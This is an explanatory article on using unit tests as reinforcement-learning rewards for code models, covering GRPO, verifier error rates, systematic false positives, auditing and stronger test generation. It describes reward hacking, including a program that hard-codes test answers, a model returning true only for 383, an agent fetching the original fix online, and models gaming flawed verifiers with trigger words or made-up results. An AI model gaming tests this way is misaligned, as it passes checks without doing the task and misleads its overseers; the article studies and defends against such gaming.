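# Verifying generated code beyond the official tests when the verdict is a training reward

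## How unit tests become a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models with a reward from an automatic check. For programming tasks the check is usually a suite of unit tests, short pieces of code that run a program on a known input and compare the result with a known answer. The model writes programs, a computer runs the tests, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards programs that pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, reports that the name RLVR was introduced with a training recipe called Tülu 3 and that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. The approach is attractive because the reward takes little compute and nobody has to label anything by hand.

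A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a generated program. During training, the verifier is normally the official tests, the suite that comes with a task. These tests accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones, so developers and auditors build stronger verifiers and then have to decide how far to trust them.

### The training loop

A round of training starts with a task, say one sentence describing a function. The model under training (the policy, in the language of the field) writes several programs for that same task, and because its output is partly random, the programs differ. The training system runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm outside, and applies the official tests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, write the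 usual reward for a program C and a suite T of input–output pairs as

$$R(C,T)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C,I_i)=O_i \text{ for every } (I_i,O_i)\in T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward depends only on the tests in T, and a program that fails any of them receives none. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes an ideal test suite.

The reward then has to change the model. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each program against the others written for the same task. If the group's rewards are r₁ to r_G, program i receives the advantage

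$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes every token (roughly a word fragment) of that program more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. GRPO also limits how much one update can change these probabilities and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 outputs per question. Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.87. A wrong program that passes the tests is therefore reinforced much more strongly on a hard task, where nothing else passes, than on an easy one. Since all tokens of a program share one advantage, the update reinforces the faulty line as strongly as the correct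 ones. When all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Where official tests come from

Some tests are assertions that people wrote by hand for the purpose. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers with basic knowledge of Python to write a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three test cases for each task. They called the resulting 974 tasks Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP.

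Programming contests supply bigger suites, but the "contest tests" in training data are often generated by the dataset's makers. A contest site prints an example or two in the problem statement and judges entries on hidden tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes CodeContests, a dataset whose makers scraped both kinds from the site Codeforces. Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so the makers generated additional ones. In the training set, an average problem has about 15 hidden tests from the contest and 79 generated tests. *VeriContest* (2026), a later dataset, reports that neither LeetCode nor Codeforces publicly releases its hidden tests, and its makers also generated their own.

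For work on whole codebases, the tests come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project that often include both a fix and new or altered tests. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the test files. They ran the tests with and without the rest of each change, and kept only candidates with at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue text and the old code. The fail-to-pass tests check the repair, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour still works. Under the official rules, a partial fix scores the same as no valid patch (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*,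 2026).

SWE-bench was built to evaluate models, but the same method can also produce training data. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that splits each merged change into a fix patch and a test patch, then bases the reward on whether the tests pass.

Tests with this history are an incomplete specification for a model's patch. The developer wrote them to show that one particular change worked and to catch anything that later broke it. They did not have to rule out every other patch someone might have written, because nobody had written those and a human reviewer was going to read the code anyway. The filtering step doesn't solve this problem, because it only confirms that the tests can distinguish the code before the fix from the code after it. It doesn't check how they handle a third version written by a model. Only 40% of SWE-bench tasks have two or more fail-to-pass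 tests, so in most tasks a single test decides whether the issue counts as resolved.

### Intent, instruction, reference solution, tests

A coding task involves four separate things: the intent (what somebody actually wants), the written instruction that the model reads, the reference solution, and the official tests. The reference solution is the program or patch that the task's makers treat as correct. For repository tasks, this is the reference fix, which many papers call the "gold patch". *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) lists the parts of a repository task as the issue text, the state of the code, the patch and the tests. It leaves out intent, which is reasonable because no file contains it.

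Any two of these can conflict. The Qwen Team notes that the intent behind a pull request may depend on offline discussions, project conventions or what the maintainers expect, and little of this appears in the instruction. Even a one-line task can be vague. One MBPP task is to count the number of squares in a rectangle, which Austin and colleagues, who created the benchmark, flagged as ambiguous.

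Tests can also require things the instruction doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, a February 2026 post about a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, describes a task from the algebra library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three separate issues in one function, and its tests cover all three, but the instruction describes only one. Models often fixed that one and failed on the other two. In another task from the post, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a patch with no function of that name fails at the import, before any test checks its behaviour.

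Reference solutions can also be wrong. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found errors in some of the solutions supplied with HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 Python tasks. The training algorithm receives only the test results, so it has no information about any of these problems.

### The oracle problem

The hard part of adding more tests is getting the correct output for each input. A few lines of code can generate a million random lists, but they don't supply the right answer for each list. Software testers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being whatever supplies the correct output for a given input.

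Working out expected outputs by hand limits the number of tests, which is why MBPP tasks have only three. Liu and colleagues ran the reference solution instead. Their tool, EvalPlus, feeds the same inputs to the generated program and the reference and compares the outputs, a technique called differential testing. Any mistake in the reference therefore becomes a mistake in the verdict. Some inputs also have no right answer, such as −4 for a function meant for positive integers, so Liu and colleagues wrote explicit preconditions to exclude them. The CodeContests team altered existing inputs, ran 30 correct solutions on each altered input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. This is a strong check, but it also discards inputs that have several acceptable answers.

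Whichever oracle it uses, a verifier can accept a wrong program (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). In training, false positives push the policy towards wrong programs, and false negatives push it away from correct ones. Gupta and Joshi combine the two error rates in the Youden index, which is one minus their sum and, under simple assumptions, scales the learning signal. To limit both errors, Xu and colleagues want tests to be sound, so that the reference solution passes them, and discriminative, so that plausible wrong programs fail.

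### One task, three wrong programs

Take this instruction: return the list without duplicates, keep first occurrences in order, leave the input unchanged. The official tests are

```python
assert dedupe([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]
assert dedupe([]) == []
assert dedupe([3, 3]) == [3]
```

Here are three programs that pass.

```python
# Program A
def dedupe(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))

# Program B
def dedupe(xs):
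    xs[:] = dict.fromkeys(xs)   # overwrites the caller's list
    return xs

# Program C
def dedupe(xs):
    table = {(1, 1, 2): [1, 2], (): [], (3, 3): [3]}
    return table[tuple(xs)]
```

All three earn a reward of 1. On the list [2, 1, 2], which the tests never use, they behave as follows.

| Program | Returned value | Input list after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | [2, 1] | [2, 1, 2] |
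| A | [1, 2] | [2, 1, 2] |
| B | [2, 1] | [2, 1] |
| C | error | [2, 1, 2] |

Program A sorts the list, and it passes the official tests because every list in them is already in ascending order. Program C hard-codes three answers and fails on every other input. Both are wrong on unseen inputs, meaning inputs that the official tests don't include, and both fail a single extra test with [2, 1, 2].

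That test doesn't catch Program B. B returns the right list for every valid input, so it would pass any number of tests of the same form, and comparing its return values with those of a perfect reference solution wouldn't help either. Its fault is in untested state, which is anything a program can change that no official test checks. Each assertion above creates a list, passes it to the program and never checks it afterwards. To catch B, a verifier has to copy the list before the call and compare the original with the copy afterwards.

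Programs A and C have real counterparts. Liu and colleagues show a program by ChatGPT that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorts them correctly, but its last line converts the result to a set, which loses the order. The program still passed the HumanEval tests. Austin and colleagues describe an MBPP task that asks for the removal of the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. No test string contains the character more than twice, and every solution they sampled deleted all occurrences. In an example similar to Program C, they asked their model to recognise Woodall numbers (the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63 and so on), and it wrote a function that returns true for 383 and false for anything else. The tests, which were included in the prompt, contained no other Woodall number. Austin and colleagues judged such cases rare, but their model had not been trained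 with passing tests as a reward.

### Honest mistakes and reward hacking

Program A looks like an honest mistake that many hurried programmers would make, and it would be just as wrong if no tests existed. Program C makes sense only as a response to the tests. It is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting the gap between what the verifier checks and what the task's makers intended.

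The Qwen Team similarly distinguishes ordinary false positives, which arise passively from poor test coverage, from reward hacking, in which the agent actively exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the original fix from the internet. The team classifies that example as a false positive, but a fetched fix can be correct code, in which case no test of the program, however thorough, should reject it. The fault is in how the agent obtained the code, and detecting that requires a record of the agent's actions.

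The distinction matters a good deal for choosing a remedy, but it doesn't affect the update. GRPO computes the advantage from the reward alone, so A and C are reinforced equally. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. An honest mistake that is rewarded can become a habit, and after enough training it may be impossible to tell from a program alone whether an error is an honest mistake or a learned habit.

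DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules such as test suites for its reasoning tasks. It avoided neural reward models (networks trained to score answers) because it had seen that large-scale training leads to hacking of these models. Test suites do prevent some hacking, since a cleverly worded comment can't change whether two lists are equal, but Program C still passes the tests.

### What a stronger verifier may check

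- Unseen inputs are the most familiar addition. They catch A and C, provided that some oracle supplies the right outputs and that the inputs are ones the task allows.

- Untested state covers the arguments of a function, files, database rows and global variables. The relevant rule is the frame condition: nothing changes except what the task asks for. The instruction in the example states it outright. Many instructions leave it unsaid, and then somebody has to decide which changes count as harmless.

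- Stated requirements without a test overlap with both of these, since the order of elements and the untouched input were each in the instruction. Others concern how a program works. Some MBPP tasks demanded a regular expression, for example, and no comparison of outputs can show whether a program uses one. A verifier has to inspect the source for that. (Austin and colleagues deleted such a demand when they cleaned up part of the dataset.)

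- Time and resource limits come mostly from contests. One problem in the AlphaCode paper allows 2 seconds and 256 MB of memory. The paper uses the term "slow positives" for programs that give right answers too slowly and pass because the tests are too small to reveal it. A version of `dedupe` that compares each element with every element it has already kept would need about 5 billion comparisons for 100,000 distinct numbers, and three tests on tiny lists cannot show that. But the instruction sets no time limit, so a verifier that rejected this version would be enforcing a requirement nobody wrote down, and unless speed was part of the intent, the rejection would be a false negative.

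## What a passed test suite can prove, and how its errors affect learning

A single failed test proves a program wrong, provided the test's input is valid for the task and its expected output is correct. Passing every test is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the program gave the right output on the inputs tested.

Better engineering can't remove this limit entirely. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs remove duplicates from every list and others don't, so no verifier can correctly decide for every program whether it does. The theorem still allows verifiers that sometimes answer "unknown", or that require a proof along with the program, which a later section covers. It also doesn't apply when the number of possible inputs is finite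 and the program has a time limit, because a computer can then try every input. But a function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to try at a billion per second.

Testers therefore run only a sample of the possible inputs. If a wrong program fails on a fraction q of inputs and each of n tests draws its input at random, all n tests miss the fault with probability (1−q)ⁿ. With 100 tests, that probability is 37% for q = 0.01 and 90% for q = 0.001. Catching the fault with 95% probability when q = 0.001 takes about 3,000 tests.

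A leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is wrong for century years not divisible by 400, such as 1900 and 2100. These are 3 years in every 400, so a test of 100 random years misses the fault 47% of the time. Rare faults like this one need targeted inputs. A tester who knows the calendar would start with 1900, which always exposes the fault.

The formula assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the distribution that q describes, and official tests rarely are. Program A in the previous section, which sorts its output, is right on only 1 in 120 orderings of five different numbers. A single randomly ordered list would almost certainly expose it, yet it passed three official tests that used sorted lists. The number of tests in a suite is therefore a poor guide to its strength unless we also know how the tests were chosen.

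### How verifier errors enter the update

Let r\* be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the reward that the verifier actually gives. Write ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate (the share of wrong programs accepted) and ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate (the share of correct programs rejected). A wrong program then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. Gupta and Joshi put both cases in one line:

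$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ +(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

The factor in brackets is the Youden index, J. If a share c of the programs in a group is correct, the group's mean reward is ρ⁺ + Jc. Subtracting this mean from a program's expected reward leaves J(r\* − c), which is the signal a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by J. The false-positive rate cancels as a separate term because it raised every program's expected reward by the same amount.

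GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so on hard tasks, where few attempts are correct, verifier errors weaken the training signal more than J implies. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct programs and 15% of wrong ones has a J of 0.80. When half the attempts are correct, the expected gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong program is 1.61, about 80% of the 2.00 gap with a perfect verifier. When a tenth are correct, the gap is 1.90, or 57% of the 3.33 gap with a perfect verifier.

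Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed this signal through a whole course of training. In their model the policy chooses among a few recurring kinds of solution to one task, some correct and some wrong. In the simplest version, with one kind of each, the probability b of a wrong program changes as

$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,\bigl[b(1-b)\bigr]^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong programs die out. At zero, training drifts without improving anything. Below zero, wrong programs take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that errors affect the rate of learning and leave its fate alone as long as J is positive, and they estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

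A faulty reference solution can make J negative. If the expected outputs contain a mistake, correct programs fail and programs that share the mistake pass. GRPO compares programs only within a task, so the relevant J is the one for that task. A dataset with an average J of 0.9 can still contain tasks that train the policy in the wrong direction.

The model's assumptions are strong. Each verdict is an independent random draw whose probability depends only on whether the program is correct. Training steps are small, and the policy must already solve the task occasionally, because training can't amplify a solution that never appears. There is also no penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, which GRPO normally includes, training settles at an intermediate error level that depends on J, so a noisier verifier does change the endpoint.

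"Fate" here also means the outcome of unlimited training, but real training has a fixed budget, so a slower rate gives a worse result. Without false negatives, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. With any random false negatives, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, because occasional rejections of correct code keep the standard deviation of the rewards up, and dividing by it no longer magnifies the small remaining signal. Cutting the remaining error tenfold then takes ten times as many steps, instead of about three times as many.

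These decay rates suggest that false negatives should be more harmful than false positives late in training. In their own code-training runs, which a later section covers, Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful at equal J, and they present this as support for the theory. The finding may well be right, but it is the opposite of what the decay rates suggest.

### What a pass is worth

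J describes how the verifier behaves on programs already known to be correct or wrong. A developer with a program that passed needs to know how likely it is to be correct. That probability is the verifier's precision, and it also depends on how many of the attempts were correct to begin with. Suppose the same verifier checks 1,000 attempts. If 500 are correct, it accepts 475 correct programs and 75 wrong ones, so 86% of the programs it accepts are correct. If only 100 are correct, it accepts 95 correct programs and 135 wrong ones, and precision drops to 41%. J is 0.80 in both cases. Precision therefore falls as tasks get harder and fewer attempts are correct, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

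In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this on real problems. They ran programs written by Qwen3-4B, a small language model, against public tests (the basic tests available at training time) and compared the verdicts with ground-truth labels.

| Problem set | Wrong programs that the public tests reject | Passing programs that are wrong |
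|---|---|---|
| TACO | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| CodeContests | 91.3% | 20.7% |

Xu and colleagues count no false negatives here, so the middle column is also J as a percentage. It barely changes from row to row, but the last column triples, mostly because the TACO problems were harder for the model. Judging by the figures, about 6% of its attempts on TACO were correct, compared with about 25% on CodeContests.

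Generating more solutions does not reliably make up for a weak verifier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), an early examination of this approach, explains that with a perfect verifier, a system that keeps generating solutions until one passes would eventually return a correct answer to any problem the model can ever solve. But unit tests pass some incorrect solutions, and the system stops at the first solution that passes, even if it is wrong.

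If attempts are independent, the first program to pass is a random draw from the programs that pass, so its chance of being correct equals the precision, however many attempts it took. By the arithmetic above, if a tenth of attempts are correct, ten attempts produce at least one pass 93% of the time, but the first pass is correct only 41% of the time. If the model can't solve a task at all, resampling will eventually return a program that passes, and it will always be wrong. Over a mixed set of tasks, extra attempts therefore add answers mainly on the tasks where a passing program is least likely to be correct.

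The limit applies to a system that uses only the verdict. Comparing the outputs of several accepted programs, or running new tests on them, adds information and can give better results. If a verifier gives a score, its users can also raise the pass mark. According to a theoretical result cited by Gupta and Joshi, the accuracy reachable with an imperfect verifier of this kind depends on how many correct answers still pass when almost no wrong ones do, and it can't be predicted from measurements made with little compute.

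### Errors that repeat

The weakest point of the J analysis, when the verifier is a test suite, is its assumption that the verifier's errors are random. Program A will pass its three tests every time they are run.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and not on the task or anything else about the output. A flaky test that occasionally fails for no reason comes close. An error is systematic if it does depend on the task or on other features of the output, as when a verifier accepts every program that sorts. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

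Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct and that the verifier accepts 15% of the wrong ones, but assume for simplicity that it accepts all the correct ones. If the errors are random, every kind of wrong program passes 15% of the time. Over many samples, each kind receives an average reward of 0.15 while correct programs receive 1, so training favors the correct ones. If the errors are systematic, 135 of the wrong programs pass every time and the other 765 never do. Those 135 get the same reward as correct programs, and averaging over more samples doesn't change that.

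If training then eliminates the 765 rejected programs and leaves the mix of accepted ones unchanged, the reward reaches 100%, but only 43% of the programs are correct, the same as the precision at the start. The tests haven't changed, but they accept every remaining wrong program, so the false-positive rate has risen from 15% to 100% and J has fallen from 0.85 to 0. A J measured before training applies only to the mix of programs produced at that point.

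The same difficulty undermines a natural repair. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a noisy channel with two known error rates and correct the update for them. One of their corrections replaces the observed reward with an estimate that is right on average. Solving the formula above for r\* gives such an estimate:

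$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

This correction requires estimating both error rates from samples, and it becomes very noisy when J is small. The other correction needs only the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi point out that both corrections must be applied after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. The idea is sound for random errors, but the formula gives every passing program the same value, so a wrong program that always passes gets the same corrected reward as a correct one.

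A repeated verifier error can stall training or ruin it, depending on what other behavior comes with the feature that triggers the error. Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a verifier for sums of decimal numbers, a task where they could always compute the correct answer. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and mostly still reasoned correctly. When the trigger was "python", they learned to write code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy collapsed.

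Egashira and colleagues average the advantage that a perfect verifier would give to outputs containing a trigger, a feature that the flawed verifier rewards. If a trigger is common at the start and this average is negative, rewarding it destroys the skill. If the average is positive, accuracy tends to level off below what it could have reached. Rare triggers with a negative average mostly faded away.

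In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true sum. A second verifier accepted only the half of that range on one side of the sum. The second verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it went worse. This is good evidence that initial error rate alone isn't enough to rank two verifiers. But the errors were artificial and the task was arithmetic. In code, a whole style of programming may trigger errors, instead of a single word.

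Systematic false negatives did less damage in the same experiments. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept learning. A model can adapt this way only if the verifier accepts some correct answer. If a repository test requires an unmentioned function name, as in the `get_annotation` task, every attempt is likely to fail and the policy learns nothing.

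### When reward rises while correctness falls

The example with 135 accepted wrong programs kept the mix of accepted programs fixed. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study which way that mix shifts. They divide outputs into correct, accepted wrong and rejected, and they assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct output. They call every accepted wrong output a hack, even an honest mistake like Program A.

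Let a be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and h the share of those that are wrong. The reward is a, and the share of correct outputs is a(1 − h). Correctness falls while reward rises exactly when

$$a\,\frac{dh}{dt}>(1-h)\,\frac{da}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted outputs is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more outputs pass. Correct outputs can rise or fall under the same reward curve. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 80%, and 20% of accepted outputs are wrong at the start. If that share grows to 40%, correct outputs rise from 40% to 48% of the total. If it grows to 60%, they fall to 32%.

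The wrong share itself grows when the following sum is positive:

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+h\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

Each s is the direction in the model's parameters that most increases the log-probability of one group: G for correct outputs, H for accepted wrong ones, and N for rejected ones. The first term is positive when moving from rejected towards correct outputs also favours the accepted wrong ones. This might happen in code, because attention to the examples in the instruction helps a model write correct programs and may help even more with a program that handles only those examples. The first term can also be negative, in which case learning the task makes the accepted errors less likely. The second term is never negative, and it grows with h. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they already are, so they can make themselves more common.

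In the simplest case Moya and colleagues work out, with one output of each kind, whichever accepted output is more common gains on the other. They note that this comes from how that small model represents its choices and needn't hold for every neural network. In their simulations, when 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, correctness improved along with the reward. At 50% it declined throughout. At 30% it improved first and then declined, so an early rise in true accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will keep rising.

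Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't determine from the training logs alone whether the decline is happening, even if the logs include every program, verdict and gradient. Their proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier and the same random choices, where every accepted program is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. Because correctness never enters the training loop, the two runs produce identical logs, and any monitor that reads only the logs gives the same answer in both worlds. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the logs alone can be guaranteed to reduce the errors and spare the correct programs.

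The proof is valid but narrower than it may seem. It assumes that every labelling of the accepted programs is possible, including one in which Program C's table of three answers is exactly what the task asked for, though anyone who reads the instruction can see that it is not. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of what a task requires can rule out labellings, and that the proof may then no longer apply. The proof does show that, without knowledge of the task, accepted errors cannot be found from rewards and other training statistics.

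### Auditing accepted programs

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted outputs to learn whether they are truly correct. The method uses the errors found to compute the parameter change that would make them less likely, then removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Under their assumptions, every accepted output is either correct or an error, and acceptance still grows at its usual rate, so any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct outputs. Errors decline and correctness rises if the correction outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward.

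The experiment used a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending, so copying it earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer during training raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

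The difference is striking, but the set-up favoured it. Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues trained the model on data in which 30% of the examples were hacks, so the errors were common and similar. The audits were also always right. For code, an audit would mean running a stronger verifier on some of the programs that pass, and the verifier's mistakes would enter the correction.

The theorem also requires audits to cover every error the policy makes. Random sampling can replace full coverage on average, but rare errors then make the estimates noisy. The guarantee weakens further if the official tests reject some correct programs, because total correctness can then fall even as the tests accept fewer incorrect ones.

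### Learning from rejections only

Xu and colleagues avoid the need for audits by not rewarding passes. Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), is for checks that can show a program is wrong but can't show that it's correct. It makes the model less likely to generate rejected programs and treats accepted ones as unlabelled.

Two safeguards keep this under control. The push against a rejected program fades once the program has become much less likely than it was under a reference copy of the model. The method also multiplies the push by the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 programs pass, the 12 failures get a quarter of the full weight, and if none pass, the group has no effect. The passes suggest that the model can produce better programs, but the method doesn't train it to imitate them.

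NOPO relies on rejections being right. Xu and colleagues assume this is true by construction for public tests, because a correct program has to pass them. That assumption is reasonable for a contest problem with one right answer per input, but less so for repository tasks like OpenAI's SymPy example, whose tests require fixes that the instructions don't mention. If another patch in the group passed those tests, NOPO would train the model against a patch that followed the instructions fully but failed them.

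Incorrect programs that pass the tests can still do harm when a model learns only from the failures. Because probabilities sum to one, making the rejected programs less likely raises the total probability of the rest, and nothing in the method directs that increase towards correct programs. Xu and colleagues concede that negative examples show a model what to avoid but not which programs should become more likely.

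The results fit this interpretation. On CodeContests, Qwen3-4B solved 25.0% of problems at the first attempt before training, 26.9% after NOPO and 37.2% after GRPO with the same public tests. On LiveCodeBench, first-attempt accuracy fell slightly after NOPO. NOPO does better when a problem counts as solved if any one of many attempts is correct. With 512 attempts on CodeContests, NOPO reached 67.0% and GRPO 48.5%, which was below the model's 51.1% before training. NOPO seems to preserve varied solutions that GRPO loses. But someone still has to find the correct program among the 512, and a system that takes the first one to pass the public tests is limited by the precision of those tests.

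## Testing accepted programs on inputs the official tests omit

Wrong programs that passed the official tests are easiest to find on self-contained programming problems. A program reads an input and produces an answer, a run usually takes less than a second, and contest sites have plenty of human solutions that can supply the right outputs. To strengthen the suite, test builders generate new inputs, remove those that violate the problem's constraints, run trusted solutions to get the expected outputs, and discard inputs on which these solutions disagree. If running all the remaining tests would be too slow, they keep only those that best separate right programs from wrong ones.

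### EvalPlus and its successors

EvalPlus added tests to HumanEval in 2023. Liu and colleagues showed ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing tests and asked for difficult inputs, which gave them about 30 per task. A simple program then altered these inputs according to their type, changing an integer by 1, dropping or repeating a list item, or cutting a piece out of a string. An hour of this produced about 1,000 more inputs per task. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.

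GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the tasks under the original tests and 76.2% under the new ones. Among the 26 models, the pass rate fell by as much as 19.3% of its original value with one attempt per task and 28.9% with 100 attempts. The drop is probably larger with more attempts because a single false positive among 100 programs is enough for a task to count as solved. The new tests also changed the ranking of the models. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored lower than ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% versus 73.2%) but higher on the new ones (67.1% versus 63.4%).

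In the same exercise, Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions and compared the two versions, which exposed faults in 18 of the 164 (11%). Ten had wrong logic, five missed edge cases and three were too slow. One solution, meant to check dates, lacked a pair of brackets and so applied the 30-day limit for April, June, September and November to every month. It therefore rejected 31 December 1999, and if used to judge other programs, it would have failed every correct one on that date.

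Running 764 tests on every program takes a lot of computation, so they also looked for a smaller suite that would catch nearly as many incorrect programs. They tried three rules for choosing tests and compared GPT-4's score under each.

| Tests kept | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to run the same branches of the code | 11.3 | 86.0% |
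| Enough to catch the same planted faults | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three rules together | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764 | 76.2% |

Selecting tests by whether they caught real wrong programs clearly worked best. Selecting them to cover every branch of the code hardly helped, because a test can run a faulty line without producing a wrong answer. But a suite selected using wrong programs keeps only tests that caught errors somebody had already collected, and a policy in training may make different ones.

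The method later produced MBPP+, an extended suite for MBPP. Researchers still use both, as in *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026). A later section discusses whether such suites also make better rewards, along with *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of false positives in training. Most newer work on stronger suites deals with contest problems, which are harder and come with time limits.

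### Worst-case inputs

A contest program must be fast as well as correct, and random inputs often fail to expose a slow one. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline in which GPT-4o produces inputs in four ways.

- LLMGen: the model writes ten small inputs itself, in the style of the examples in the problem statement.
- RPGen: the model writes a Python function that returns a random input within the stated ranges, and the pipeline runs it 20 times. This gives large inputs, which language models can't reliably write out by hand.
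- SPGen: this replaces RPGen when answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no". The model writes a function for each category. One Codeforces problem asks how many multiplications by 2 and 3 turn one number into another, with −1 as the answer if it can't be done. For almost all random pairs the answer is −1, so a program that always prints −1 would pass random tests.
- HackGen: the model describes several flawed programs, works out what would make each one fail or run out of time, and writes a function that generates such inputs.

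A problem from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, ABC139C, shows why the last of these is useful. Up to 100,000 squares of various heights stand in a row. The task is to find the most steps you can take to the right, starting from any square and moving only to squares that are no higher than the one you're on. A good solution goes through the row once. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, wrote a program that starts again from every square and walks until it has to stop. The program gives the right answer on every input, but it failed AtCoder's official tests because it's too slow.

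The program passed the small tests from LLMGen and the large random ones from RPGen. Random heights rarely fall for long, so the program makes fewer than two comparisons per starting square on average, or about 170,000 for a full row. HackGen produced rows with rising, alternating and falling heights. On the falling row, every walk continues to the end, which takes about 5 billion comparisons, and the program timed out. The other two patterns stop each walk almost at once, so a large input was not enough to expose the problem.

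Slowness is a common fault in generated code. He et al. found that 30.0% of the wrong programs from three language models exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the wrong programs written by people. Rejecting slow programs is fair here because the contest states a time limit.

### Where the expected outputs come from

GPT-4o also writes a validator for each problem, a function that checks whether an input satisfies the constraints. Under the prompt, the validator must check anything the problem statement "guarantees", but it may skip a constraint that would take too long to check. Some invalid inputs can therefore pass the validator, which matters because a correct program is allowed to crash on them.

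The pipeline then runs up to eight human solutions on the remaining inputs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it keeps the inputs with the agreed outputs. He and colleagues produced tests for 26,600 of the 32,500 problems that had at least one available solution, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem. For 6.6% of the problems, every supposedly correct solution was wrong. For another 5.9%, the agreement check removed all the outputs, and for 3.7% the pipeline produced no valid inputs.

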